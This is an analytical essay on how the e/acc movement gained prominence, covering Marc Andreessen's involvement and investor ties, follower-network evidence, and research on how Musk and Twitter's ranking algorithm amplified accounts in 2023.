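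Andreessen had also done his own reading, so the founders were not his only route to accelerationist ideas. When Nick Land came up, he said he was no expert but would "channel my inner Nick Land", and explained the theory at length. In this account, science, finance and free thought had combined a few centuries ago into a system that was itself a kind of growing intelligence, and a modern company was already "a crude AI". He then discussed Marx, Lenin and an Oxford philosopher's defence of Marxist history. He still treated the founders as worth consulting, and asked them how they rated the chances of "misfits and renegades" against the big AI laboratories, what the LLaMA leak would change over the next year, and what might turn the argument over AI violent.

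Andreessen's account of Lenin also applies to e/acc, though he probably did not intend it to. In his telling, Lenin spent 25 years as a crank whose articles nobody read, running "a fringe operation with no money behind it", until the German government put him on a train to Russia with gold and funding, and a day after walking across St Petersburg unrecognised he was dictator. Andreessen's moral was "beware of scribblers" and of governments that back them. He was warning about AI safety writers, whose ideas he feared the European Union would adopt. But his account is a general theory of how obscure ideologies win, in which the patron matters at least as much as the idea. Andreessen was in a position to be that sort of patron for e/acc.

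Nobody in the transcript offers the founders money, staff or a job. When Masad asked how to fight an international AI safety regime, Andreessen said he didn't know, then suggested either building things before the rules arrived or settling in for "a long war". This is only weak evidence against secret sponsorship, because people arranging it would be unlikely to do so in front of an audience. The participants also talked about e/acc as small and unfinished, which is stronger evidence. Masad, who had earlier called it "super viral", now said it was "still kind of a nerdy thing" and had no catchy answer to the fear that AI would kill everyone. Bayeslord fully agreed.

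The Space also gives some idea of why investors would like the movement. Verdon told listeners that talented engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy could quit and build a company, and venture capitalists need a steady supply of people who do that. Masad complained that businesses had no open model as good as GPT-3 to adapt for their own uses, and his company, Replit, was one such business. Andreessen also had a personal reason. He had been a visible figure in technology when the Unabomber was sending bombs by post, and he said he had never opened physical mail since. He thought people who literally believed the world was ending would do anything. Sincere fear and financial interest were both reasons to support the movement, so it is very hard to say how much each mattered.

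### The hosts' ties to Andreessen's firm

Masad was not a neutral interviewer, because Andreessen's firm had invested in his company, Replit (then spelled Repl.it). The firm led Replit's $4.5 million seed round (an early investment in a young company) in October 2018, according to EdSurge's *Coding Platform Repl.it Raises $4.5M in Seed Round, Sees User Growth* (2018). Replit credited Andreessen and his colleague Andrew Chen with championing the deal and called Andreessen "an especially valuable partner". On 25 April 2023, about seven weeks after the Space, Replit (2023) announced that it had raised a further $97.4 million at a valuation of $1.16 billion, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz's growth fund. Deals of that size usually take weeks or months to arrange, so the two sides may well have been negotiating when the Space took place.

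This gave Masad a strong reason to be pleasant to Andreessen, but much less reason to promote e/acc, since Andreessen was still asking what it was. Masad may have brought the founders and Andreessen together, or bayeslord may just have sent an invitation.

About a week later, on 11 March, both founders appeared on the podcast Moment of Zen for more than two hours. The investor Erik Torenberg and the entrepreneur Dan Romero joined them, as did Nathan Labenz, who is named in the episode's title as a participant in its debate on AI safety. One chapter covers objections to e/acc and another covers the case for AI safety. An organiser who wanted only publicity would probably have left those chapters out, although a long, respectful argument is also good publicity.

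Romero had a financial tie to Andreessen's firm before the podcast. His company, Merkle Manufactory, was building Farcaster, a protocol for social networks. The Block's *Ex-Coinbase exec raises $30 million led by a16z for decentralized social network* reported that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had led the company's funding round, which BNN Bloomberg dates to July 2022. Bloomberg's *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers* (2026) reported that Romero said in January 2026 that the company would return the $180 million it had raised.

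Torenberg now works for Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns his podcast company, Turpentine. *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) announced both in April 2025, more than two years after the founders' appearance, so his current job doesn't show that he was working for the firm in 2023.

The same announcement does describe older ties. In 2014 the firm backed Product Hunt, a website for discovering new technology products, where Torenberg was the first employee. He and the firm had since invested in several of the same companies, including Replit. Andreessen wrote that the two had spoken "nearly every day" since 2019. Ben Smith has separate evidence of the friendship, which is useful because a note welcoming a new partner will naturally play it up. In May 2022 the academic Richard Hanania set up a private group chat of "smart right-wing people" at Andreessen's request,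 and Torenberg was a member.

The founders named e/acc that same month, but Smith's account doesn't mention e/acc or connect its founders to the chat. The writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, who was once in a group with Andreessen, told Smith that an outsider would think everyone in these circles was "arriving at conclusions independently", when a small group of people were talking to one another. If Andreessen, Torenberg and their friends discussed e/acc in private, their later endorsements were closer to one decision than to several. Outsiders are unlikely ever to find out whether they did, because the members set many of the messages to delete themselves.

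Shared investors are also weaker evidence than they look, because nearly everyone in Silicon Valley has them. Replit's backers in 2018 included Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. In the Space, Verdon accused OpenAI of wanting to design AI from the top down. One could therefore use Replit's investor list to tie Masad to either the movement's patrons or its targets.

These dated ties connect Andreessen to people who gave the founders an audience in March 2023, ten months after the movement was named. None of the ties involves Verdon or bayeslord. This is roughly what one would expect if a well-connected circle had noticed an existing movement and spread the word, or if Andreessen had asked his friends to help. The eight-day gap between the Space and the podcast is consistent with either explanation.

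### "E/acc" in the profiles

Prominent people had the label in their profiles by 28 July 2023, the date of a Business Insider report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Effective accelerationism*. The Irish Times (2023) named Andreessen and Tan among those who had added it, though it wrongly called Tan a co-founder of Y Combinator. The New Atlantis lists others whose attention the movement had caught: Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom, which makes customer service software; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former American official. Only "some" of those listed added the label to their names or biographies, as a sign of solidarity.

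We know much less about why these people joined than about why Andreessen did. Tan had spent the preceding years on local politics in San Francisco, organising recall campaigns and supporting a political group that tech workers had founded. According to The New Atlantis, many of the technologists who took to e/acc did not work on AI. They had lived through years of public anger at their industry, then a collapse in venture funding from its 2022 peak, and they liked a movement that told them to be proud of building things. For them, "e/acc" could mean little more than being tired of apologising. The movement's founders had written about Fisher's theorem, but people with a grievance about the press and the regulators used the label as a badge. Studio Dirt likewise distinguished e/acc the body of ideas, which is not an ideology according to the movement's own texts, from e/acc the label in Twitter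 bios.

Famous supporters can make a movement respectable, and e/acc's opponents saw this happening. When someone in an online discussion among effective altruists asked for serious critiques of e/acc, one reply advised ignoring it because its arguments were unusually bad and its supporters were not politically or socially powerful. The same person thought it was important to engage with other AI accelerationists, outside e/acc. Another participant had been inclined to agree, but pointed out that the head of Notion and the president of Y Combinator now identified as e/acc. (The reference to the head of Notion may be a mistake for Prucha.) This participant argued that ignoring the movement might slow its growth, but might also let it win over people who would have listened to a rebuttal. A third doubted that e/acc had achieved anything concrete. Nobody in the exchange suggested that e/acc's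 arguments had improved, and its opponents were reconsidering because of who had joined.

The effect on the movement's reach is harder to establish. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had "just reached 50K followers" when *Forbes* identified him in December 2023, but that total doesn't show how many people came because of Andreessen. E/acc memes were already doing much better by the end of January 2023, before Andreessen appeared in the Space. Verdon also said that executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their moves. He had a motive to believe this, but it may be true, since those executives could see that important investors were reading the same accounts.

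Visibility had a cost too. Support from billionaires was unlikely to calm the outsiders whom, as Grimes had warned, e/acc's slogans were frightening.

### The manifesto and later interviews

The fullest endorsement came on 16 October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of about 5,000 words. Andreessen ends it with a list of "patron saints" and tells readers to study their work "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first, but only because the list is alphabetical by first name and the "@" sign sorts before the letter A. Another Twitter account follows, then Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. Still, a venture capital firm was sending its readers to two pseudonymous Twitter accounts as sources on a par with famous economists. This went further than the sympathy expressed by a profile tag, because it credited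 the movement's founders with ideas.

Two ideas in Andreessen's manifesto also appear in Verdon's remarks. Andreessen writes that "we believe in embracing variance", and Verdon had said in the March Space, citing Fisher, that anyone who wants to go fast has to "embrace variance". The wording is so similar that Andreessen may have borrowed it, although a venture capitalist, whose profits come from a few extreme successes, already has reason to favor variance. The manifesto also has a section on the "techno-capital machine", a term Verdon used constantly. However, it credits Land, whose work Andreessen had shown in March that he already knew.

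The manifesto's claim that this machine "is not anti-human" and works for us is better evidence that Andreessen drew on e/acc. In the Space, he had described Land's version as one in which humans were the machine's slaves. Masad replied in effect that e/acc keeps the machine without the pessimism, since capitalism "keeps giving", and Andreessen said, "It's actually good." The manifesto follows e/acc rather than Land on this point. But even this is not conclusive, because Andreessen had remarked earlier in the conversation that one could read the theory as a right-wing endorsement of capitalism, so he may have reached the view by himself.

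The manifesto's differences from e/acc are easier to see. It defines "accelerationism" as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", but it never uses the term "effective accelerationism" or makes the founders' argument from entropy. AI is one topic among many. Andreessen also wants far more nuclear power, free markets and a population of 50 billion, and he lists "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names under which a "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology. He invites people to join a creed under his own label, "Techno-Optimism". So by October the founders of e/acc were two of the many authorities for a wider programme, much of which Andreessen had supported before he met them.

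He kept their label, though. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, Andreessen responded on Twitter with the equivalent of "I told you so", but it "looked a lot more like 'e/acc'", according to Lichtenberg (2023) in *Fortune*. He seems to have used "e/acc" as a quick signal on Twitter and "Techno-Optimism" for the long statement on his firm's website. At some point he also took up the physics. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast interview his firm posted in August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss e/acc's thermodynamic roots. If the founders changed his thinking, they probably did so after he had joined them.

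Journalists have given conflicting accounts of the relationship. Business Insider wrote that the movement had "won over" Andreessen and Tan, which makes them converts. In December 2023, Tim Smith wrote in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* that Andreessen had inspired the subculture, which reverses the order of events. Only nine months earlier, Andreessen had been a guest asking whether he qualified. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* comes closest to the March transcript, saying that Andreessen formalised a position already popular among technology executives and Twitter posters.

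Torenberg had bayeslord back on 9 February 2024, this time on his podcast Upstream, for an episode called *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024). Asparouhova wrote the New Atlantis essay on the movement, and the episode's notes link to an article she and bayeslord had written together. Her essay is therefore a sympathetic account by someone who worked with one of the founders. This doesn't cast doubt on its list of adopters, which other reports partly confirm, but it may explain their motives too generously.

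Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, interviewed Verdon in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, after *Forbes* had revealed Verdon's name. Lonsdale opened by asking why e/acc was "going viral among tech's elite". He says that the movement "resonates with us" and promises to consider the best arguments against it. The introduction emphasizes Verdon's start-up and his work at Google under co-founder Sergey Brin. Verdon had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or status, but his host was now recommending them partly because of both. Lonsdale was later in a large group chat that Torenberg launched in the summer of 2024, too late to explain anything that happened in 2023.

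## What follower networks can show

Andreessen and his friends gave e/acc's founders a hearing, but it is hard to tell how much of the movement's audience came through them and how much came through small accounts passing the label along. The natural evidence would be a follower network, a map of which accounts follow which others, but nobody appears to have published one for e/acc. The only direct evidence is a few follower counts and rough impressions of who used the label. The rest has to be inferred from studies of other Twitter users, which are useful mainly for showing what such networks look like when nobody is organising them.

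### The counts that exist

Verdon had 50,000 followers at the time of the *Forbes* article and 67,100 soon afterwards, according to Santiago Cortés's Studio Dirt essay, *E/acc rising*. If both numbers are right, he gained about 17,000 followers, a third of his previous total. This is the only change in his follower count with both a start and an end date, and it followed a news story rather than an investor's endorsement.

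Verdon's first 50,000 followers are compatible with almost any explanation of how the movement grew. Since he had to start again with a new account in 2022, most of them probably arrived within about eighteen months. A steady 3,000 a month would suit the grassroots explanation, while a few thousand before the Twitter Space with Andreessen in March 2023 and the rest after it would suit amplification much better. A reliable count from February 2023 would help considerably in deciding between them, but none has come to light.

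The number of people who used the label is even less certain. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, the December 2023 *Forbes* article that named Verdon, Baker-White (2023) wrote that Andreessen, Tan and "several dozen other Silicon Valley luminaries" had begun to align with e/acc. Santiago Cortés looked at profiles that carried the label and found plenty of well-connected technologists, but "many more are just regular users". Neither article gives a total for the ordinary users. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, said e/acc had grown from what seemed a fairly small subculture into one with "a very loud voice". A few hundred energetic people can be very loud on Twitter, so his remark is weak evidence of the movement's size.

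Even an accurate count of accounts may not show how many people are involved, because some accounts may be automated. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) studied the 92,078 accounts at the core of the Black Lives Matter retweet network during two days of June 2020. It classified 55% of them as behaving like automated accounts, though the share fell as low as 42% with stricter cut-offs. Black Lives Matter clearly had real supporters, so a large number of bots around a movement doesn't make it fake. There is no comparable estimate for e/acc. Follower counts also don't measure how many people see a post, since Twitter's engineers changed the ranking system in February 2023 to push Musk's posts up users' feeds, according to Fortune (2023).

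### A map that leaves out the largest accounts

The closest thing to a map of the network around e/acc is a project by a programmer on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning, who wanted to find the most authoritative people in online discussion of AI. The programmer picked about 50 Twitter accounts by hand, looked at whom they followed, and kept expanding outwards. The ranking roughly resembled Google's early search ranking. An account scored well if many others followed it, and better if those followers also scored well. An AI model checked up to 1,000 tweets from each account to confirm that its owner discussed AI.

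For the top 740 or so accounts, the programmer collected about 400,000 tweets, had a model summarise each person's opinions, and sorted the summaries into five groups. The first group thinks good institutions and engineering can make AI safe. The second expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default. The third wants to scale up AI as directly as possible, the fourth supports open-source AI, and the fifth doubts that current systems will lead to general intelligence. None of the groups is called e/acc, but e/acc supporters would most likely have been placed in the third or fourth.

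The project can't show that e/acc never had a network of its own, because it grouped people by what they wrote and used follower data only to decide whom to include. For frequent posters, the latest 1,000 tweets would mostly date from well after 2023. The starting accounts were also chosen for "high quality AI discourse" by someone who hoped to help effective altruist organisations and might not have started with e/acc meme accounts. At most, the project shows that e/acc was not the obvious name for a bloc of opinion among the specialists who ranked highly.

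The project also excluded accounts with more than 300,000 followers, on the grounds that they are too popular to reveal much about a niche. That makes sense for finding specialists, but it means the map can't be used to measure what the largest endorsers did for e/acc, and it makes any movement look more bottom-up than it was. The cutoff would have kept Verdon, who had 67,100 followers, but removed a celebrity investor with a million.

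*The Wellness Pipeline*, a paper on a far-right subculture on X that mixes politics with health advice, mapped 42 accounts found through online fieldwork. It concluded that a few prominent accounts dominated, with support from alternative media outlets. A researcher could do a similarly small study of e/acc by hand, but the choice of accounts would affect the result, because researchers exploring a subculture tend to find its famous members first. Even a fair map from a single date would show who was central but not the order in which people joined.

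### Why San Francisco accounts follow one another

We should expect many of e/acc's supporters in San Francisco to follow each other even if they are strangers who have not coordinated. A map showing that nearly all of them did so would therefore be weak evidence of a coordinated campaign.

In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) matched about 1.1 million Twitter accounts to American voter records, which gave them each user's age, race, party and home address. They collected follower lists between September 2020 and January 2021 and examined 17.5 million ties. Geographic proximity predicted who followed whom better than anything else they measured, and much better than party. The number of other people who lived as close or closer was a better measure of proximity than raw distance, since someone in Montana may have few potential contacts within a mile and someone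 in Manhattan has thousands.

In their full model, which holds the other factors constant, living in the same state makes a tie four times as likely. If both people live in the most densely populated tenth of neighbourhoods, a tie is 3.8 times as likely as for most other pairs. These neighbourhoods are mainly in the centres of big cities, including San Francisco, and their residents have more than twice as many followers in the data as the average user. Multiplying the two estimates gives a factor of about fifteen for two people in central San Francisco, before accounting for the distance between them. People of similar ages also follow one another more. A group of engineers in their thirties in one city would therefore be densely connected even if they had never discussed e/acc.

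Quintana-Mathé and colleagues worked from a single snapshot and do not claim to know why neighbours follow each other. Their data also cover registered voters, whereas the people who argue about AI online are an unusual and very international group. Most ties are long-distance, with a median of 915 kilometres, because most people live far from any given user. Still, the result sets a baseline. Ties among e/acc's San Francisco accounts would be evidence of coordination only if those accounts were more tightly connected than other local technologists of the same age, and even then friendship would be a likelier explanation than a sponsor.

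A shared profile label raises a similar problem. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, studied lists of preferred pronouns such as "she/her", another short label that spread through Twitter profiles. They compared about 3,000 American users who had such a list with about 3,000 who did not. Users with pronouns disproportionately followed, and were followed by, other users with pronouns. Tucker and Jones offer three explanations. People may choose to follow those who display the label. They may follow people who resemble them in politics, age or hobbies, and who therefore also happen to display it. Or they may copy the label from accounts they already follow.

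All three would produce the same cluster, but they have very different implications for e/acc. If people copied the label from accounts they already followed, it matters whose accounts those were. If the cluster consists of technologists who had followed each other for years, the label may have changed only how the network looked. Tucker and Jones suggest examining when each person added the label, but nobody has done this for e/acc.

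### An example with invented numbers

The same movement can look grassroots when measured by number of accounts and elite-driven when measured by followers. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 ordinary people put "e/acc" in their profiles and have 300 followers each, for a total of 600,000. Two famous investors do the same and have 1.4 million followers between them. The investors are 0.1% of the accounts but have 70% of the followers.

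Real follower averages are skewed in the same way. In Tucker and Jones's sample, American users without pronoun lists had a mean of 2,742 followers. Excluding verified accounts, which were only 1.55% of the group, cut the mean to 1,232.

However, adding up followers counts some people many times. Ordinary adopters in a close-knit movement mostly share an audience, so suppose their 600,000 followers are only 100,000 different people, each of whom follows six adopters on average. Suppose also that 200,000 people follow both investors, so that the investors' joint audience is 1.2 million. If 80,000 of the adopters' 100,000 followers also follow an investor, the adopters add only 20,000 people to that audience. The whole movement can then reach 1.22 million people, and the investors alone can reach 98% of them.

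A follower total can't show whether the investors' endorsements amplified the movement unless we also know when people joined. Suppose the investors adopted the label fifteen months after it appeared, and the movement had 2,000 followers five months later. If 1,500 of them joined before the investors and 500 joined after, growth was 100 a month throughout and the endorsements made no visible difference. If only 200 joined before and 1,800 joined after, the same total would support the case for amplification.

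| What one counts | Share belonging to the investors, or that they could have influenced |
|---|---|
| Accounts with the label | 0.1% |
| Followers, simply added up | 70% |
| Different people within reach | 98% |
| Ordinary adopters who joined after them, steady growth | at most 25% |
| Ordinary adopters who joined after them, late surge | at most 90% |

Even a surge in adoption after the investors joined wouldn't prove that they caused it, since a newspaper article or a new AI model might have appeared in the same month. Someone who sees the label on six friends' profiles may also be more likely to adopt it than someone who sees it once on a billionaire's. Most of what we know about e/acc concerns its prominent accounts. Andreessen and Tan were plainly a tiny share of the accounts and probably had a large share of the potential audience, but we don't know the order in which everyone else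 joined.

### The study that would decide it

A study of e/acc would need the date each account added the label and the date each follow began. A researcher could then list, for each adopter, the earlier adopters that account already followed, and remove Andreessen, Tan and the other large accounts from the data. If nearly every remaining adopter still followed an earlier one, the label could have spread without the large accounts. If most later adopters had followed no earlier adopters except the large accounts, its spread probably depended on them.

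This would establish what was possible, but not what caused what. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) provide the best model for studying causation in *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification*. They studied two accounts that regularly retweeted others in support of a cause: the novelist J.K. Rowling, with 14 million followers, and Jorts the Cat, a humorous pro-union account with about 200,000. For each person these accounts retweeted, they collected the new followers gained in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the first retweet.

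A popular post wins followers whether or not a celebrity retweets it, so Smith and colleagues compared Rowling's and Jorts's followers with people who did not follow them. The non-followers could still see the post spreading but were much less likely to see the retweet. On the day of the retweet, the rate of new follows for the poster rose more among the celebrity's followers than among non-followers, so the retweet was the likely reason. This was true for both accounts. Rowling's effect appeared to be largest for people who were already prominent and shared her cause, and smallest for people who were not prominent and did not share it.

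After the spike, Rowling's followers became slower to follow some of the people she had retweeted. Smith and colleagues think this is partly because the retweets led people to follow accounts sooner than they otherwise would have. If e/acc worked in the same way, a repost by Andreessen would have brought the founders a burst of followers, many of whom were already likely to find them. Whether that counts as creating the movement or only speeding it up is partly a matter of judgment, since gaining an audience a year early may change how a movement develops.

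Applied to e/acc, this method would compare Andreessen's followers with technologists who did not follow him, in the weeks around his first repost of Verdon and around the day he changed his profile. A clear jump in use of the label among his followers alone would favour amplification. Equal growth in both groups would suggest that the label was spreading by itself, or that some event had reached everyone. The method would still miss anyone who heard about e/acc on a podcast or in a private group chat.

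The main obstacle is that the data have become very hard to get. Twitter's old interface for researchers and developers returned followers in order, a page at a time, and the code that marked each page happened to contain a timestamp. Smith and colleagues used these timestamps to estimate when each person had followed. Request limits still restricted them to two cases, and they could not see people who had unfollowed or deleted their accounts.

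Access to Twitter data then shrank in 2023, the year investors took up e/acc. *HINENI* (Handzlik, Jones and Skiena, 2024) describes a collection of profile texts from 420 million Twitter users, taken from a random 1% sample of tweets since 2012. The collection ends in June 2023, when the platform changed its data access, one month before "e/acc" can first be firmly dated in Andreessen's and Tan's profiles. Handzlik and colleagues expect that no more complete open resource of this kind will ever exist.

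The public version would also be a poor guide to e/acc's early growth. It keeps one profile text per user per year, which is too coarse to show who copied whom, and it drops any term that appears in fewer than one in 10,000 profiles. In a yearly sample of eight million American accounts, about the size of Tucker and Jones's 2021 sample, a label would need about 800 users to be included. The collection covers profile text and location but not display names, where some adopters put "e/acc", according to The New Atlantis.

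Researchers may still have some of the evidence in their saved files. The original 1% sample recorded each user's profile at the time of each tweet, so anyone who kept the raw files could search those from 2022 and early 2023 for "e/acc" and at least work out the order in which some of the first adopters took up the label. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone who stored raw follower lists from the old interface also has the approximate dates of those follows, perhaps without realising it. For the months after June 2023, X probably holds the only complete record.

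## Elon Musk and the platform's ranking algorithm

E/acc's founders built their audience on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought five months after they named the movement. People who say he helped them may mean that he promoted their accounts himself, that he changed Twitter in ways that suited provocative accounts without ever having heard of theirs, or that he sponsored the movement by giving it money or something else of value. Musk is on record complimenting a founder once, but there is no known evidence that he sponsored the movement. There is decent evidence that the platform rewarded the founders' style in early 2023, but it's much less clear that Musk was the reason.

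### Musk's contact with the founders

In December 2023, Baker-White reported that Musk had praised Verdon's memes with three fire emojis. She did not say whether Musk reposted anything or when he made the compliment, so it could have come before or after Andreessen and Tan adopted the label. It is also unclear whether he followed either founder, or when he started. The existing evidence is very limited, though a careful search of Musk's replies might find more.

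Musk's compliment probably helped Verdon, since Musk owned the platform, but it didn't make Musk a patron of e/acc. Sam Altman had also jokingly sparred with Verdon on Twitter, according to the same article, and that didn't make Altman a patron either. The New Atlantis doesn't include Musk in its list of technology figures who had noticed the movement.

Verdon did not talk about Musk as if they were close. In the March 2023 Space with Andreessen, he guessed that Musk had bought Twitter because he wanted to take civilisation to other planets and had to "fix the culture" as well as build rockets, since a pessimistic culture would never get there (rough transcript on diyhpl.us). That December he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would "love to talk to him" about how AI should advance. This remark suggests that Musk was not his backer, though Verdon could have been hiding the relationship.

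The influence we can document runs from Musk to the founders. Swarthy illustrated the first e/acc text with one of Musk's old posts about consciousness. At the time, Musk did not own the platform and had no apparent reason to know the group existed.

### The purchase and the pause letter

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 28 October 2022. His ownership can't have produced the label, which dates from May, but it began before e/acc posts started to attract much attention that winter. The timing is therefore compatible with his ownership having helped the posts gain attention.

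The effect of Musk's purchase on e/acc is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The September 2026 Axios article *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* points out that Musk "didn't create 'AI Twitter'". Researchers and industry figures were already influential there, so when ChatGPT set off a race to build AI, the people in the race already had a place to argue about it. A simple comparison of e/acc before and after October 2022 would credit Musk with any growth that ChatGPT caused. A better test, which no one seems to have run, would compare e/acc accounts with equally popular but less provocative accounts about AI. If both grew at the same rate that winter, ChatGPT is the likelier cause. If the e/acc accounts grew faster, a change in ranking becomes more plausible, although the public might also have developed a taste for provocation about AI.

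Musk's public position on AI is a bigger problem for the theory that he backed the movement. In March 2023, the same month the founders spoke with Andreessen and Grimes, he was among the first to sign the open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, and they called for new auditing, certification and regulation. E/acc's founders had opposed this sort of control since the movement began. In November, Lichtenberg described a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers" and wrote that Musk "surprisingly leads" the doomers' ranks.

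Fridman asked Verdon whether admiring Musk was a contradiction. Verdon said it was "somewhat" of one, but that people should "look at the actions, not just the words." He said Musk had seen the danger of OpenAI cornering the market and shaping culture through its models, and had set up a competitor, xAI. E/acc also wanted many competing AI developers, so Verdon thought he and Musk were "very aligned" on this point. He added that Musk was hedging his bets with Neuralink, which makes brain implants, because if he couldn't stop AI he could help people merge with it.

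This is fair up to a point. Founding an AI company does speed up AI, whatever its founder says about the risks. But signing a letter that asks governments to step in is also an action. A more cynical reading is that a pause would have given Musk's new company time to catch up with OpenAI. In that case he was serving his own interests, which only sometimes matched e/acc's. The fire emojis may have meant only that he enjoyed the movement's jokes, which he could do while disagreeing with it.

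### What Twitter showed people in February 2023

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the platform favoured accounts like the founders'. It reanalyses data that Smitha Milli and colleagues collected from 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023, three and a half months after Musk's purchase and just before the founders' Space with Andreessen.

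At the time, Twitter offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts a user followed. The algorithmic feed, "For You", ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, and included posts from strangers. Milli's team recorded both feeds for the same person at the same time, so differences between the feeds can't be due to comparing different people. An account that appears for more people in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one has gained from the algorithm. The data contain about 205,000 appearances of 171,000 tweets from 63,400 accounts.

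About 77% of the participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants in their main analysis with a similar left-leaning one. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. No other account gained nearly as much. President Biden's official account ranked second in both feeds but fell from 74 people to 68. The satirical newspaper The Onion fell from 46 to 3, and the Associated Press from 52 to 12. The algorithmic feeds also contained only about half as many different accounts as the chronological ones. The algorithm therefore concentrated attention more than users' own choices of whom to follow would have, and much of the extra concentration was on Musk.

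The researchers then looked for characteristics that the winners shared. They took the 2,667 accounts that at least three of the 376 participants followed, and used a regression to estimate how each characteristic related to an account's gain or loss, holding the others constant. One characteristic was whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since he bought Twitter. Another was how many of its tweets were "agitating", meaning that Google's Gemini model judged them to be stirring up conflict. To check the model, one of the researchers labelled 200 tweets without seeing its answers. The agreement between them, measured by the F1 score, was 0.7, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such a fuzzy category, but it still means many errors.

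Attention from Musk had the strongest positive association with an account's exposure of any factor measured. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.93, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. An account that Musk had interacted with reached 1.5 more of the 376 participants, or about 4 more per 1,000 users. The effect size is large despite this small difference because most accounts' exposure varied very little.

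Some of the other characteristics are relevant to e/acc as well.

| Characteristic of the account | Exposure in the algorithmic feed, other things equal | Relevance to the e/acc founders |
|---|---|---|
| Musk replied to or retweeted it | Higher | Unknown for this period |
| More agitating tweets | Higher | Probably helped them |
| More political tweets | Lower | May have hurt them when they wrote about regulation |
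| More links to other websites | Lower | Would have hurt posts that linked to their essays |
| More photos or GIFs | Lower | Would have hurt many ordinary memes |
| Number of followers | No clear difference | Being small was not clearly a handicap |

The algorithm did not favour everything the founders did. A sharp one-line insult aimed at "decels" was probably the ideal e/acc post, and a link to a long essay on thermodynamics was close to the worst. In an exploratory analysis, right-leaning accounts that were agitating but not especially political did best. The founders' accounts may fit that description, but the analysis counted an account as right-leaning if its followers leaned right, and we don't know whether the founders' followers did.

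Right-leaning accounts generally did better in the algorithmic feed, even among Democrats, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for Musk's attention, agitating content and the other characteristics. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance, and with only 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. An algorithm can therefore benefit a group such as e/acc without favoring its opinions. If the founders' posts did well, they may have done so because they were rude about opponents.

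### Was it Musk's doing?

Efstratiou and colleagues caution that their findings are not necessarily causal. Musk mostly replied to accounts rather than retweeting them, and he can only reply to posts he sees. If the algorithm was already promoting an account, Musk was more likely to see it, and his reply would then be a result of its visibility. The measure was also crude, because one reply in November counted the same as a reply every day, and it seems unlikely that a single old reply would still be raising an account's visibility in February. It seems more likely that Musk tended to interact with the kind of account the algorithm favoured anyway, and that his attention then helped somewhat. Consistent with this, the accounts he had interacted with were more agitating than a random sample of others.

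Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, recount that Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers work on boosting his posts after President Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. The game was on 12 February 2023, the second day of Milli's data collection, so some of the extraordinary reach of Musk's account probably reflects that intervention. This is good evidence that he was willing to change the ranking for his own benefit, but not that he changed it for anyone else's.

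The study's main limitation is that it has no data from before Musk took over, so it can't show what changed. Some earlier work suggests continuity. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Huszár and colleagues (2022), conducted with Twitter's own staff on around two million users, which found that the algorithm already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. They also cite Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), who used automated accounts and found that the algorithmic feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts. Neither team measured agitating content as this study did, but the platform was evidently not neutral before Musk took over.

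The founders' accounts were also much smaller than those in the regression. To be included, an account needed at least 3 followers among 376 people, or 0.8%. If Twitter had 50 million American users, an account that 0.8% of them followed would have had 400,000 American followers, eight times Verdon's total when *Forbes* named him that December. Either founder's account is therefore very unlikely to have been included. We can't tell from these data whether attention from Musk matters more for small accounts, because they have more room to grow, or less, because few people have engaged with their posts before.

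### What a repost from Musk can do

Musk's personal effect is easier to see in a case where he promoted someone openly. In December 2024 he began praising the AfD, a far-right German party, and its leading candidate, Alice Weidel. Two researchers tracked what happened to her account in *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk’s attention on X?* (2025), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

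On 20 December Musk wrote that only the AfD could save Germany. Around 28 December he reposted Weidel for the first time, and that post reached 15 million views. On 9 January he held a live public conversation with her on X, and the next day she gained almost 150,000 followers. In total she gained nearly 400,000 in a few weeks. The researchers tracked her most viewed posts over 36 hours and found that views rose sharply only on posts Musk had reposted, shortly after he did so. They found no similar jumps for four other leading German politicians. Weidel's views also rose much more than her retweets, which suggests that a few accounts with enormous audiences were spreading her posts.

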